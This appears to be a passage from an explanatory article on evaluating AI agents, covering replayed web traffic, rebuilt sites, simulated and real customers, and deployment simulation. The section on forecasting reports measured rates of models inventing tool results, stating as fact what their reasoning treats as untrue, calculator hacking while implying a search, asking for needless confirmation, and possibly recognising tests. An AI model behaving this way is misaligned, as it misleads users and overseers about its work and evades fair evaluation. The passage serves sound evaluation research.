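Without the fourth step, an unmatched request could fetch today's version of a page, and the agent would see a mixture of old and new prices. The fifth step is necessary because a fixed list of responses isn't enough when the agent asks for something that isn't on the list, as *Replayable Financial Agents* points out.

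*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that records and replays an agent's network traffic in this way, including the model's replies. The paper defines a function, K(s), for matching requests and proves that replay is deterministic. The tool's documentation, *agrepl* by Taiwrash, describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". A lookup is repeatable because the same key always returns the same stored response.

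The tool agrepl replayed five recorded workloads 250 times in total with 100% fidelity, and it cut the median time per step by 98.3%. The model's replies were also recorded, so these replays test the tool and not the agent's behavior. To measure behavior, an evaluator has to replay only the website and send the agent's requests to the live model. The agent can then make, for example, 200 new attempts at a task on a booking site that stays the same.

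### Deciding which requests are the same

Two visits to the same page rarely send identical requests. For the hotel search, the proxy might treat the parts of a request as follows:

| Part of the request | Example | Include in the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Page | `/rooms/search` | Yes |
| City and dates | `city=Lisbon&checkin=2026-12-20` | Yes |
| Type of rate | `rate=refundable` | Yes |
| Time of the request | `t=1796428800` | No |
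| Session token, which identifies one visit | `sid=8f3a61` | No |

If the key used to match requests to recorded responses includes the time or the session token, requests from a new visit will match nothing in the recording. If the key leaves out the rate type, a search for refundable rooms may return a page of non-refundable ones, and the evaluator could blame the agent for the resulting booking.

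In *Server replay with POST*, a user of the proxy program mitmproxy describes having both problems while replaying POST requests, which send data such as a completed form. Requests that looked identical to the user didn't match when the key included the data. After the user set mitmproxy to ignore the data, every form got the first recorded response.

*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) automatically finds the parts of requests that change. An agent uses a site once while the system records every request in full. The system then plays the session back and collects the requests that have no match. It compares each one with similar recorded requests to identify the parts that changed, then writes rules to leave those parts out of the key for that site. It also invents responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as those that count visitors. Finally, it plays the session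 back with the network cut off to check that the rules work.

This procedure finds what changed, but not whether the change matters. For example, a booking site might fill in tonight's date by default. The date in the request would then be different every day, but it also determines which rooms are available. A person should therefore review the rules for any page that affects the result.

Kar and colleagues made their recordings to train agents and kept only those in which an agent completed the task, which left about 15,600 recorded environments. This makes sense for training, but an evaluator who selected tasks the same way would probably overestimate agents' success rates, because each task in the test would already have been completed by at least one agent.

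The current time can also affect a replay outside the requests. Booking calendars usually disable past dates, so a recording in which someone books a room for December 20 may stop working on December 21 unless the evaluator sets the browser's clock back. The agent program may read the clock too. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a replay system in which a component that reads the current time can pass the permissive mode but fails the strict one, which reports the event that differed.

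### Pages that depend on earlier actions

Sometimes two identical requests should get different responses. The basket page has the same address before and after the agent adds a room. If the proxy stores one response per key, the basket will look the same whatever the agent does. Serving the responses in their recorded order works only while the agent makes its requests in that order. If the person who made the recording opened the basket only after adding a room, an agent that opens it before adding one will see a room it hasn't added.

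A better key can't fully solve this, because the recording contains the server's responses but not the program and database that produced them. Features that run entirely in the browser still work, since the recording includes the page's scripts, so an agent can open a menu or choose a day in a calendar in an order nobody recorded. For tasks that change stored data, Kar and colleagues had a coding agent write new websites instead.

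### Archives, self-hosted sites and rebuilt sites

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed around what recordings do well. It uses web archives, which are files of recorded traffic, and short tasks that a person could complete in at most 20 actions, such as selecting a start date or editing a spreadsheet cell. Every run gets its own copy of the archive, so no changes carry over between runs and nothing reaches the real site.

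If the archive contains all the files a page needs, the page can look exactly like the original. Otherwise, the replay server displays an error. The main limitation is coverage, because an agent can't use anything that requires a response nobody recorded, and sites that block robots are often impossible to archive. Srivastava and colleagues recorded only 29 real websites.

Self-hosted sites have working servers and databases, so when an agent adds an item to its basket, the item appears there. *WAREX* (2025) describes two widely used collections. WebArena includes a shop, a forum, a map and an encyclopedia that evaluators can run on their own machines. REAL has replicas of popular websites, such as "Omnizon" for Amazon. The evaluator can let an agent buy something, then restore the database and start again.

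It is harder to say which real site the results apply to. WebArena's shop represents online shops in general rather than a specific one. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) modeled ten self-hosted sites on real ones and checked the self-hosted versions with automated tests, replays of known solutions and manual inspection. Such checks can confirm that a site works as its developers intended, but not that the real site would respond the same way.

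In return, the researchers could compare runs in a way that no live site allows. Their sites record the exact state after each meaningful action, so they could find the last state that a successful run and a failed run shared. For most agents, the first mistake after that was usually opening the wrong item's page. The method also revealed differences between agents with similar overall scores. UI-TARS succeeded on 37% of tasks and GUI-Owl on 34%. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49% of the time against 43%), but was less likely to finish the task correctly after finding it.

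Rebuilt sites are meant to combine a working server with a close match to a particular website. *WebHarbor* contains 153 of them. Coding agents wrote the sites, and human reviewers compared each one with the original and carried out every task from start to finish. The reviews were necessary, since 13 of the 26 sites in a pilot had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. Each site went through two or three rounds of review, each lasting one to two hours.

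*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also automated the reviews. One AI system, the builder, explores the real site, records what each action does and makes a copy. A separate verifier, which can't edit the code, compares the copy with the recorded evidence. The builder then repairs any errors, or returns to the original site to collect more evidence if there isn't enough. The builder approved its own work in 219 of 229 recorded checks, but the verifier found discrepancies in 39 of them. The project had produced 244 sites by October 2026. For the 84 sites with recorded costs, model use averaged at least $2.63 per site.

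Xie and colleagues compared their copies with WebHarbor's on five websites:

| Test | WebHarbor | WebAnything |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity to the original | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Match with the original's text | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Pages judged closer to the original, out of 14 (two ties) | 0 | 12 |
| Capabilities covered in interaction tests | 80% | 75% |
| Interaction tests passed | 76.7% | 63.3% |

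WebAnything's copies looked more like the originals, but WebHarbor's worked better. The sample is small, Xie and colleagues were testing their own system, and the text comparison put the original and the copies under different conditions. Still, the results show that an evaluator can't judge a copy from screenshots. If the cancel button on a copied hotel site does nothing, an agent that notices it made a wrong booking can't cancel it, and the evaluator will record an error that the agent could have corrected on the real site.

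Rebuilt sites are also least complete where an agent does something unexpected. WebHarbor's builders implement the pages and functions that a chosen set of tasks requires, along with some surrounding content. This is enough to test whether an agent can book a room. But if an agent tries to misbehave in a way nobody planned for, such as changing the account's password, the page it needs may not exist, and the evaluator would not see what the agent would have done there.

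### One site in several versions

Even a perfect copy goes out of date when the original changes. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested how much this matters by building an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. The versions imitate web design from different periods and are based on pages saved by the Internet Archive. The articles, products and 231 task goals are the same in every version, which makes 1,386 tasks in all. Any difference in success beyond chance must therefore come from the version.

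Ishmam and Marino found that agents working from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes. Agents that read the page's text became brittle if they were trained on only one version. A small model's success rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7% after training on demonstrations from several versions, but the demonstrations also included another model's reasoning and plans, which may account for part of the gain. An agent's success rate on a single recording is therefore likely to change when the site is redesigned, especially if the agent was trained on that recording.

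The versions differ in many ways at once, so the experiment doesn't identify which feature confuses an agent. For example, some older versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, while newer ones may have pop-up advertisements. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) allows a more precise test, using six mock websites. In one variant of a task, the agent chooses a travel date from a pop-up calendar, and in another it types the date into a field. The instruction and the test for success stay the same. Of the 87 variants, 82 change exactly one control. The first published results don't separate the variants from the original tasks, so they don't yet show which controls cause trouble.

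The same design would work for the hotel banner. On a site they control, evaluators could turn "Only 1 room left" on or off without changing anything else on the page.

### The claim each environment supports

Researchers should report whether a result came from a live website or a recording of one, because "the agent books the wrong room in 4% of runs" means something different in each case.

| Environment | Coverage | Fidelity | Reset | Claim it supports |
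|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live website | Everything the site lets the agent do | The original, as this visitor saw it | None | The agent did this on this site on this date, or did it at this average rate over the test period |
| Archived traffic | Recorded pages, and features that run in the browser | Can be exact for recorded pages | Complete | The agent does this at this rate on this site as recorded on this date, in runs that stay within the recording |
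| Self-hosted site | Everything its developers built | Often no particular original to match | Complete, including the database | The agent does this at this rate on this software with this data |
| Rebuilt site | The functions its builders chose to copy | Measured on a sample of pages and actions | Complete, including the database | The agent does this at this rate on a copy that passed these checks |

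To check whether a copy's result applies to the real site, an evaluator can run some of the same tasks on both. Suppose the agent chooses a non-refundable room in 6% of 200 runs on the copy and 12% of 200 live runs in which the final request is blocked. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 11.6. The copy probably makes the agent look safer than it is, but the true gap could be negligible or very large. A live sample of this size can show that a copy is badly misleading, but it can't confirm that a failure seen once in 1,000 runs on the copy is equally rare on the real site.

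## Testing agents with people, who cannot be reset

An evaluator can copy a booking site and rerun it from the same page, but can't do this with the customer. Suppose a hotel company wants to compare two support agents, A and B. A customer who has booked a non-refundable room by mistake asks agent A to cancel it. The agent answers that the rate doesn't allow refunds, and the customer gives up. To find out whether agent B would have done better, the evaluator would have to return the customer to the moment before that answer. But the customer now knows the rule, may be annoyed, and would probably describe the problem differently again. If agent B talks to someone else instead, that person may be more patient or better at explaining.

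Even two customers who begin with the same message soon have different conversations. *KnowSim* (2026) points out that an assistant's reply shapes the user's next message, which then affects the assistant's score. If agent B asks how the mistake happened and the customer mentions a medical emergency, B has information that agent A never received. B deserves credit for asking, but was also lucky that this customer had a good reason.

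### What random assignment recovers

The usual remedy is to let chance decide which agent each customer gets. Let Yᵢ(A) be 1 if agent A would solve customer i's problem and 0 if it wouldn't, and define Yᵢ(B) in the same way. The company wants to know

average effect = average over all customers of [Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A)]

We observe only one of the two values for each customer. But the average difference equals the difference between the two averages, and a randomly chosen group of customers gives an unbiased estimate of each average. Suppose each agent serves 200 customers, and A solves 110 of their problems (55%) while B solves 130 (65%). The estimated effect of using B instead of A is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 19.5.

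The evaluator has to count everyone assigned to an agent, including those who leave halfway. If an agent frustrates people until they close the chat, counting only those who stay will make it look better than it is. Several conversations with the same person also provide less evidence than the same number with different people, for the same reason that forks of one snapshot do.

As with the disk warning, the two rates don't show what would have happened in a particular case. Agent B might solve every problem A solves plus another 10%, or it might solve 45% that A would fail and fail 35% that A would solve. The company would probably want to know which is true, since in the second case it should send some customers to A.

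Letting each customer try both agents in random order doesn't solve this problem, because customers remember the first conversation when they start the second. Random order balances out that effect only if each agent affects the other's conversations equally. If agent A annoys people more than agent B does, coming second will hurt B's results more than A's.

The 400 customers also provide only 400 conversations, and the evaluator can't go back to the third message in any of them and try a different reply. If B never promises a forbidden refund in its 200 conversations, the company can conclude only that B makes such promises in fewer than about 1.5% of conversations.

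Tests with people are expensive, but cheaper tests can give misleading results. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study, compared the results people got using models with the models' own scores on medical exam questions about the same topics. The exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with the results people got.

### Replaying a real conversation up to the next reply

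In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that uses conversations people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
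2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real service as possible.
3. Run an automated search of the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, which is a language model that labels replies for one kind of misbehavior. The share of replies it labels is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

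The hotel company could do the same. It would keep the customer's request, delete agent A's answer and let agent B write its own, 200 times if necessary. The company can restore the conversation exactly from the saved text, but it can't return the customer to the state they were in at that point.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but a grader that misses half the violations will miss them both times. A forecast can therefore match the measured rate even though both are too low.

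Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories of behavior they tracked, eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine covered forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tools.

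The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before its release. They then improved the method and filed a new set on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The table shows five of the final forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
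| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Writes hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| States as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

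### How the forecasts compared with simpler ones

OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the simulation on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%).

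Three of the existing tests' six wrong predictions were about extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so the tests predicted no change each time. This is a weakness of the tests, but it accounts for much of the gap in accuracy between them and the simulation. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the tests seven times.

An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this forecast, but it didn't. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). They say this is partly because many rates hardly changed between the two models. The simulation was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

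This split favors the simulation, because in the first group, reusing the old rate is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. An evaluator also doesn't know before release which group a behavior belongs to. But reusing the old rate can never predict an increase, so it would have missed the tripling of false claims about tools, which the simulation predicted almost exactly.

The worst forecast was for using the browser as a calculator, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The method predicted a steep drop, but the rate about tripled and ended up 21 times the forecast. Assuming the old rate would continue would have been more accurate. The method did better at discovering the behavior, since the automated search would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

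### Errors from the environment and from the prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model. After release, the evaluator can separate the two by running the new model again on prefixes from its own real conversations:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / simulated rate on new prefixes) × (simulated rate on new prefixes / forecast)

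The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so any difference comes from the environment or chance. The second factor keeps the model and the environment fixed and changes only the prefixes. The two errors can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the real service, and they have since corrected this. Tools that depend on changing outside data remain a problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers had a language model simulate such tools for coding agents.

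The method also can't measure very rare behavior. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one message in 200,000.

Few evaluators have a large supply of recent conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, to forecast real-world misalignments. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work than for the rest. Old, short chats are therefore a poor substitute for records of people working with an agent.

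### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real conversations, simulated conversations and traditional tests, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and for thoughts about how others would oversee or grade it.

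| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76.0% |

The classifier seemed to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

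This is good evidence that real prefixes remove the obvious signs of a test. However, the simulated conversations in this experiment all began with prefixes from GPT-5.2 itself. In a forecast for a new model, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the experiment didn't test whether the new model could detect that they don't sound like its own.

### Why one reply is not a conversation

The simulation stops after the new model's reply because the recorded user's next message was a response to a different reply. Suppose agent A refused the refund and the customer wrote, "Then can I at least move it to March?" If agent B has already offered to change the dates, this message makes no sense. The recording can't show whether the customer would have accepted agent B's offer, asked for a different week or insisted on a refund.

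Some failures develop only over several messages. Agent B might refuse a forbidden refund twice and give in the third time. Prefix replay can catch this if some customers complained three times to agent A, although the earlier refusals would then be A's rather than B's. If A usually satisfied people after one complaint, the company would have few such prefixes to test B on.

Williams and colleagues reply that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. OpenAI adds that it may still be an important way to make the simulations more realistic. Their reply is plausible for average rates in ordinary chat, because the prefixes already contain many users' reactions to a similar model. It is less convincing for an agent that behaves very differently from its predecessor, and it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether the customer eventually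 got the room changed. Simulating more turns also requires a simulated user, whose mistakes could cancel out the benefit.

### Simulated customers

In tau-bench, a widely used set of 165 airline and retail tasks, a language model plays the customer. It receives private instructions, such as which order to return and what to accept instead. The agent receives the company's rules, along with tools for changing the company's database. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the expected state and gives the customer any required information. In a successor, tau2-bench, the customer can act too, for instance by turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

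The evaluator can save a simulated customer like any other program, and can give agents A and B the same customer in the same state or fork the conversation before the fourth message. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat the user as the part of the environment that determines

P(next message | conversation so far, assistant's latest reply)

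A simulator replaces these probabilities with its own. Suh and colleagues note that models simulating users tend to respond predictably, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

The simulated customer may not follow its instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent on 375 tasks from the tau-bench family, with seven models each playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the customer model, too wide a range for chance alone to explain. The customer had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the runs in which the agent succeeded. One customer claimed to have turned off airplane mode but had not.

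The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. This hardly changed how often the agent succeeded, but successful runs had about one fewer tool call on average. If a customer opens with a name and phone number, an evaluator will learn little about whether the agent checks customers' identities, and the success rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Simulated customers compared with people

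A simulator that follows its instructions may still be unrealistic, so researchers have also tested agents with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They also ran the same agent with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

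The transcripts suggest why. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and complain less than people did. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

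People's judgments of success also differed from tau-bench's scores. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, and failed or only partly done in 33% of those it scored as successes. A customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the company's rules, so neither measure can replace the other.

A simulator can get the average about right and still be wrong about individual tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first ran an agent five times on each retail task with a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50% by design. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close. But they also compared the rates at each level of difficulty:

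calibration error = sum over levels of (share of conversations at that level) × |success rate with people − success rate with the simulator|

This came to 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. These errors ran in opposite directions, so they mostly cancelled in the average. Part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed is probably chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of five failures in a row. Repeating the simulated runs on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap is chance.

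The simulator also matched some groups better than others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 people. An evaluator who uses one simulated customer for everyone would miss this difference.

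Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding something or doing only part of what the task required. A company that studied only simulated failures might keep correcting the agent's tool calls when it should be improving how the agent handles confused customers.

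The people in both studies were acting out written instructions and had none of their own money at stake, so real customers may differ from them too. The medical study found a similar problem, with models scoring better with simulated users than with people. The simulated results also varied in a less realistic way and correlated only weakly with the results from people.

Training on real messages can make a simulator more useful. Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model scored higher with its own simulator, but people preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. People preferred the copy trained with a simulator that had been trained on real messages from WildChat 58.1% of the time. A higher score from a simulated user can therefore mean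 that the assistant has adapted to that simulator.

### Simulators built from recorded sessions

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) try to simulate how a particular person would have responded to a different coding agent. A language model extracts from a recorded session what the user wanted, how they judged the work and what prompted each request. After every turn by the new agent, the simulator checks which requests the agent has met and which ones now apply, then writes the next message in the user's style. For example, if the original user complained about an early commit, the simulator complains only if the new agent also commits too early.

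Kim and colleagues compared the simulated messages with the real ones in 89 sessions. The average similarity was 53.2 out of 100 for a single message and 44.9 for three in a row, so the simulation becomes less like the real user as it continues.

Similarity to the recording doesn't show how the simulator handles an agent that behaves differently from the recorded one. To test this, the researchers ran two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that the user had objected to and one told to avoid them. A good simulator should usually give the second version a better score. With their simulator, the second version won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulators, it won 51 to 56%, which was not distinguishable from chance.

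A simulated user can sound like a person without reacting to mistakes as a person would. One of the three simulators came from *SWE-Together* (2026), where four annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of transcripts. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments, so they could barely tell the difference. Kim and colleagues found that in 96% of its runs, this simulator had no suitable message in its script at least once and simply accepted the agent's work or told it to continue.

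### Testing the simulator itself

An evaluator can check a method for judging simulators by applying it to a simulator with a known fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, created ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping early, approving broken work or favoring one agent. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of them. Simulators that approved broken work received higher combined scores than the normal ones. A new set of measures by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults, but they designed it in response to these gaps, so it still needs testing on faults that other people have chosen.

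They also used six simulators to replay 351 real sessions and rank nine agents, then compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The closest match had a Kendall correlation of 0.67, so it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the ranking from real users. It came from SimulatorArena, a 2025 project that gives simulators profiles of the users they imitate. But another simulator was better at preserving individual users' goals and requirements, so the best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

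Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The hotel company could use simulated customers to narrow twenty versions of its agent to two, then randomly assign real customers to those two. If both versions solve about 60% of problems, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points takes about 740 customers per version.

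## What can be concluded when an agent departs from the recording

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on recorded traffic from a hotel site, and in some runs the agent opens a cancellation page that nobody opened during the recording. The recording can't show how those runs would have ended. A recorded conversation has the same problem once the agent gives a reply that isn't in the recording. The evaluator also can't build a trajectory tree without an environment to fork.

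Departures are hard to avoid, because evaluators mostly want to test agents that behave differently from the one in the recording. In *The Replay Gap*, Ashritha Gonuguntla measured how soon departures begin. Two Qwen models repaired software at temperature zero. Gonuguntla then returned to a point 30% or 70% of the way through each run and let one of the models continue in a working copy of the environment. When the other model took over at the 30% point, its first command differed from the recorded one in 74 to 77% of cases, and on average 3 to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference. When it took over at the 70% point, 34 to 39% of the remaining steps did.

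The models departed even from their own recordings. When each model continued its own run from the 30% point, the larger one matched 74% of the remaining steps before the first difference, and the smaller one matched 27%. Any change in a command's text counted as a difference, even a harmless one, so matching requests by their effect would keep a recording usable for longer.

Gonuguntla also tried predicting the result of each switch from the new model's own complete run on the same task. These predictions were wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or actual result was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they give no reason to trust a prediction that ignores departures.

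When an agent departs from the recording, an evaluator can stop the run, use evidence from other agents' logs, or have a model generate the missing response. Stopping the run requires the fewest assumptions, and generating the response requires the most.

### Stopping the run and reporting bounds

Suppose the agent makes 200 attempts to book a refundable room on the recorded site. It succeeds in 120 and fails in 50, and in the other 30 it departs from the recording. The evaluator can stop those 30 runs and calculate the success rate in the worst and best cases:

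if all 30 would have failed: 120 / 200 = 60%

if all 30 would have succeeded: (120 + 30) / 200 = 75%

The success rate among these runs lies between 60% and 75%, whatever the missing pages contained. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such a quantity partially identified, meaning the data are compatible with more than one value. The statistician William Cochran used bounds like these in 1953 for surveys that some people hadn't answered, but gave up on them because they were often very wide. The economist Charles Manski applied the idea to questions of cause and effect in 1990, and many people now call them Manski bounds.

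Dropping the 30 runs and reporting 120 / 170, or 71%, is correct only if the dropped runs would have succeeded as often as the others, and there are good reasons to doubt that. An agent may open the cancellation page because it has just booked the wrong room. If only 3 of the 30 runs would have succeeded, the true rate across all 200 runs is 61.5%. The agent may also depart because it checks the refund rules more carefully than the person who made the recording, and if 27 would have succeeded, the rate is 73.5%. Counting every departure as a failure isn't neutral either, because it counts gaps in the recording against the agent.

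Dropping the runs that depart can also produce an unsupported ranking. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 130 runs, fails in 60 and departs in 10. With departures dropped, the first agent looks better, at 71% against 68%. But the second agent's success rate could be anywhere from 65% to 70%, a range entirely within the first agent's bounds, so either agent could be better.

The bounds describe only these 200 runs, so the evaluator must also account for sampling error to make a claim about the agent's success rate on this recording. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) does this for a similar problem, where some reviews needed for a comparison never took place. It fills in the lowest and then the highest possible score for each missing review, then widens the resulting range at both ends with a method by Guido Imbens and Manski. For the hotel agent, the range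 becomes about 54% to 80%.

Departures weaken claims about rare failures the most. If 3,000 runs all finish without a wrong booking, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If 30 of the 3,000 instead depart from the recording, all 30 could have ended in a wrong booking, so the upper bound rises to about 1.4%. More runs won't help much, because the number of departures grows with the number of runs.

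### Narrowing the bounds

Some runs are already decided when the agent departs. If the agent had mistakenly made a final, non-refundable booking in 8 of the 30 departing runs, those 8 are failures whatever happens next, and the upper bound falls to 142 / 200, or 71%. The evaluator should write the rule for such cases before looking at the runs, and apply it only where no later action could repair the mistake.

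Further narrowing requires an assumption about the missing outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that similar cases have similar average outcomes. They estimate the result directly where the data cover the new agent's choices. Elsewhere they limit how far the average outcome can move from that of the nearest covered cases:

difference in average outcome ≤ L × distance between the cases

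Suppose the covered runs most like the 30 departures succeeded 70% of the time, and the evaluator allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points. Between 15 and 27 of the departures would then have succeeded, and the overall rate would be between 67.5% and 73.5%. If the evaluator allows 40 points, the range widens to between 64.5% and 75%. The evaluator can't determine the right value of L, which sets the allowed difference, from the data, so Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values and reporting how the conclusion changes.

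This is reasonable when the agent searches for December 21 instead of December 20. The distance between a cancellation page and a search page is much harder to judge. The method also covers only single decisions, so an evaluator would have to treat everything after the departure as the outcome of one choice.

### Matching choices in another agent's logs

If many agents have already used the site, one of them may have taken the action the new agent chooses. The simplest way to use their logs is to keep only the cases in which the old and new agents choose the same action.

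Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, worked this out at Yahoo. Its front page highlighted one of about 20 news articles, and they wanted to know how often visitors would click if a different program chose the article. For some visitors, the site had picked an article at random and logged whether they clicked. The method works through this log:

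1. Take the next logged visit and ask the new program which article it would show.
2. If it picks the article that the visitor saw, keep the visit and record whether the visitor clicked.
3. If it picks another article, discard the visit. The program must not learn anything from it.
4. At the end, divide the clicks by the number of visits kept.

Li and colleagues prove that a sequence of kept visits has the same probability as it would if the program had run live. The proof requires that visits are independent and come from the same population, and that the site chose among the K articles uniformly at random. Every visit then has a 1/K chance of being kept, whoever the visitor is. The estimate is unbiased if the evaluator continues until a set number of visits have been kept. With a log of fixed length, the number of kept visits varies, which can introduce a small bias. But for a program that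 doesn't learn during the test, the error shrinks as the log grows.

The method discards 19 of every 20 visits. Yahoo still had enough data because it had logged about 40 million events over ten days in November 2009. During those ten days, the site used a real selection program for another group of visitors. The click rates estimated from the random log were very close to that group's rates on each day, even though the available articles changed and editors sometimes overrode the program.

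The choices in agents' logs are rarely random, which can badly distort the result of matching. Suppose half of all hotel searches happen on quiet days and half on busy ones. The old agent sorted the rooms by price in 80% of runs on quiet days, but only 20% on busy days. Runs with sorting succeed 90% of the time on quiet days and 50% on busy ones, so a new agent that always sorts would succeed 70% of the time. Of 100 logged runs, the matching runs are the 50 in which the old agent sorted. Forty are from quiet days, with 36 successes, and 10 are from busy days, with 5 successes. Matching therefore gives a success rate of 41/50, or 82%, which is too high because the old agent sorted mostly when the task was easy.

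### Weighting the logged runs

If the evaluator knows how likely the old agent was to make each choice, weights can correct this distortion. Each matching run gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that the old agent would sort, which is 1.25 on quiet days and 5 on busy days:

(36 × 1.25 + 5 × 5) / 100 = 70%

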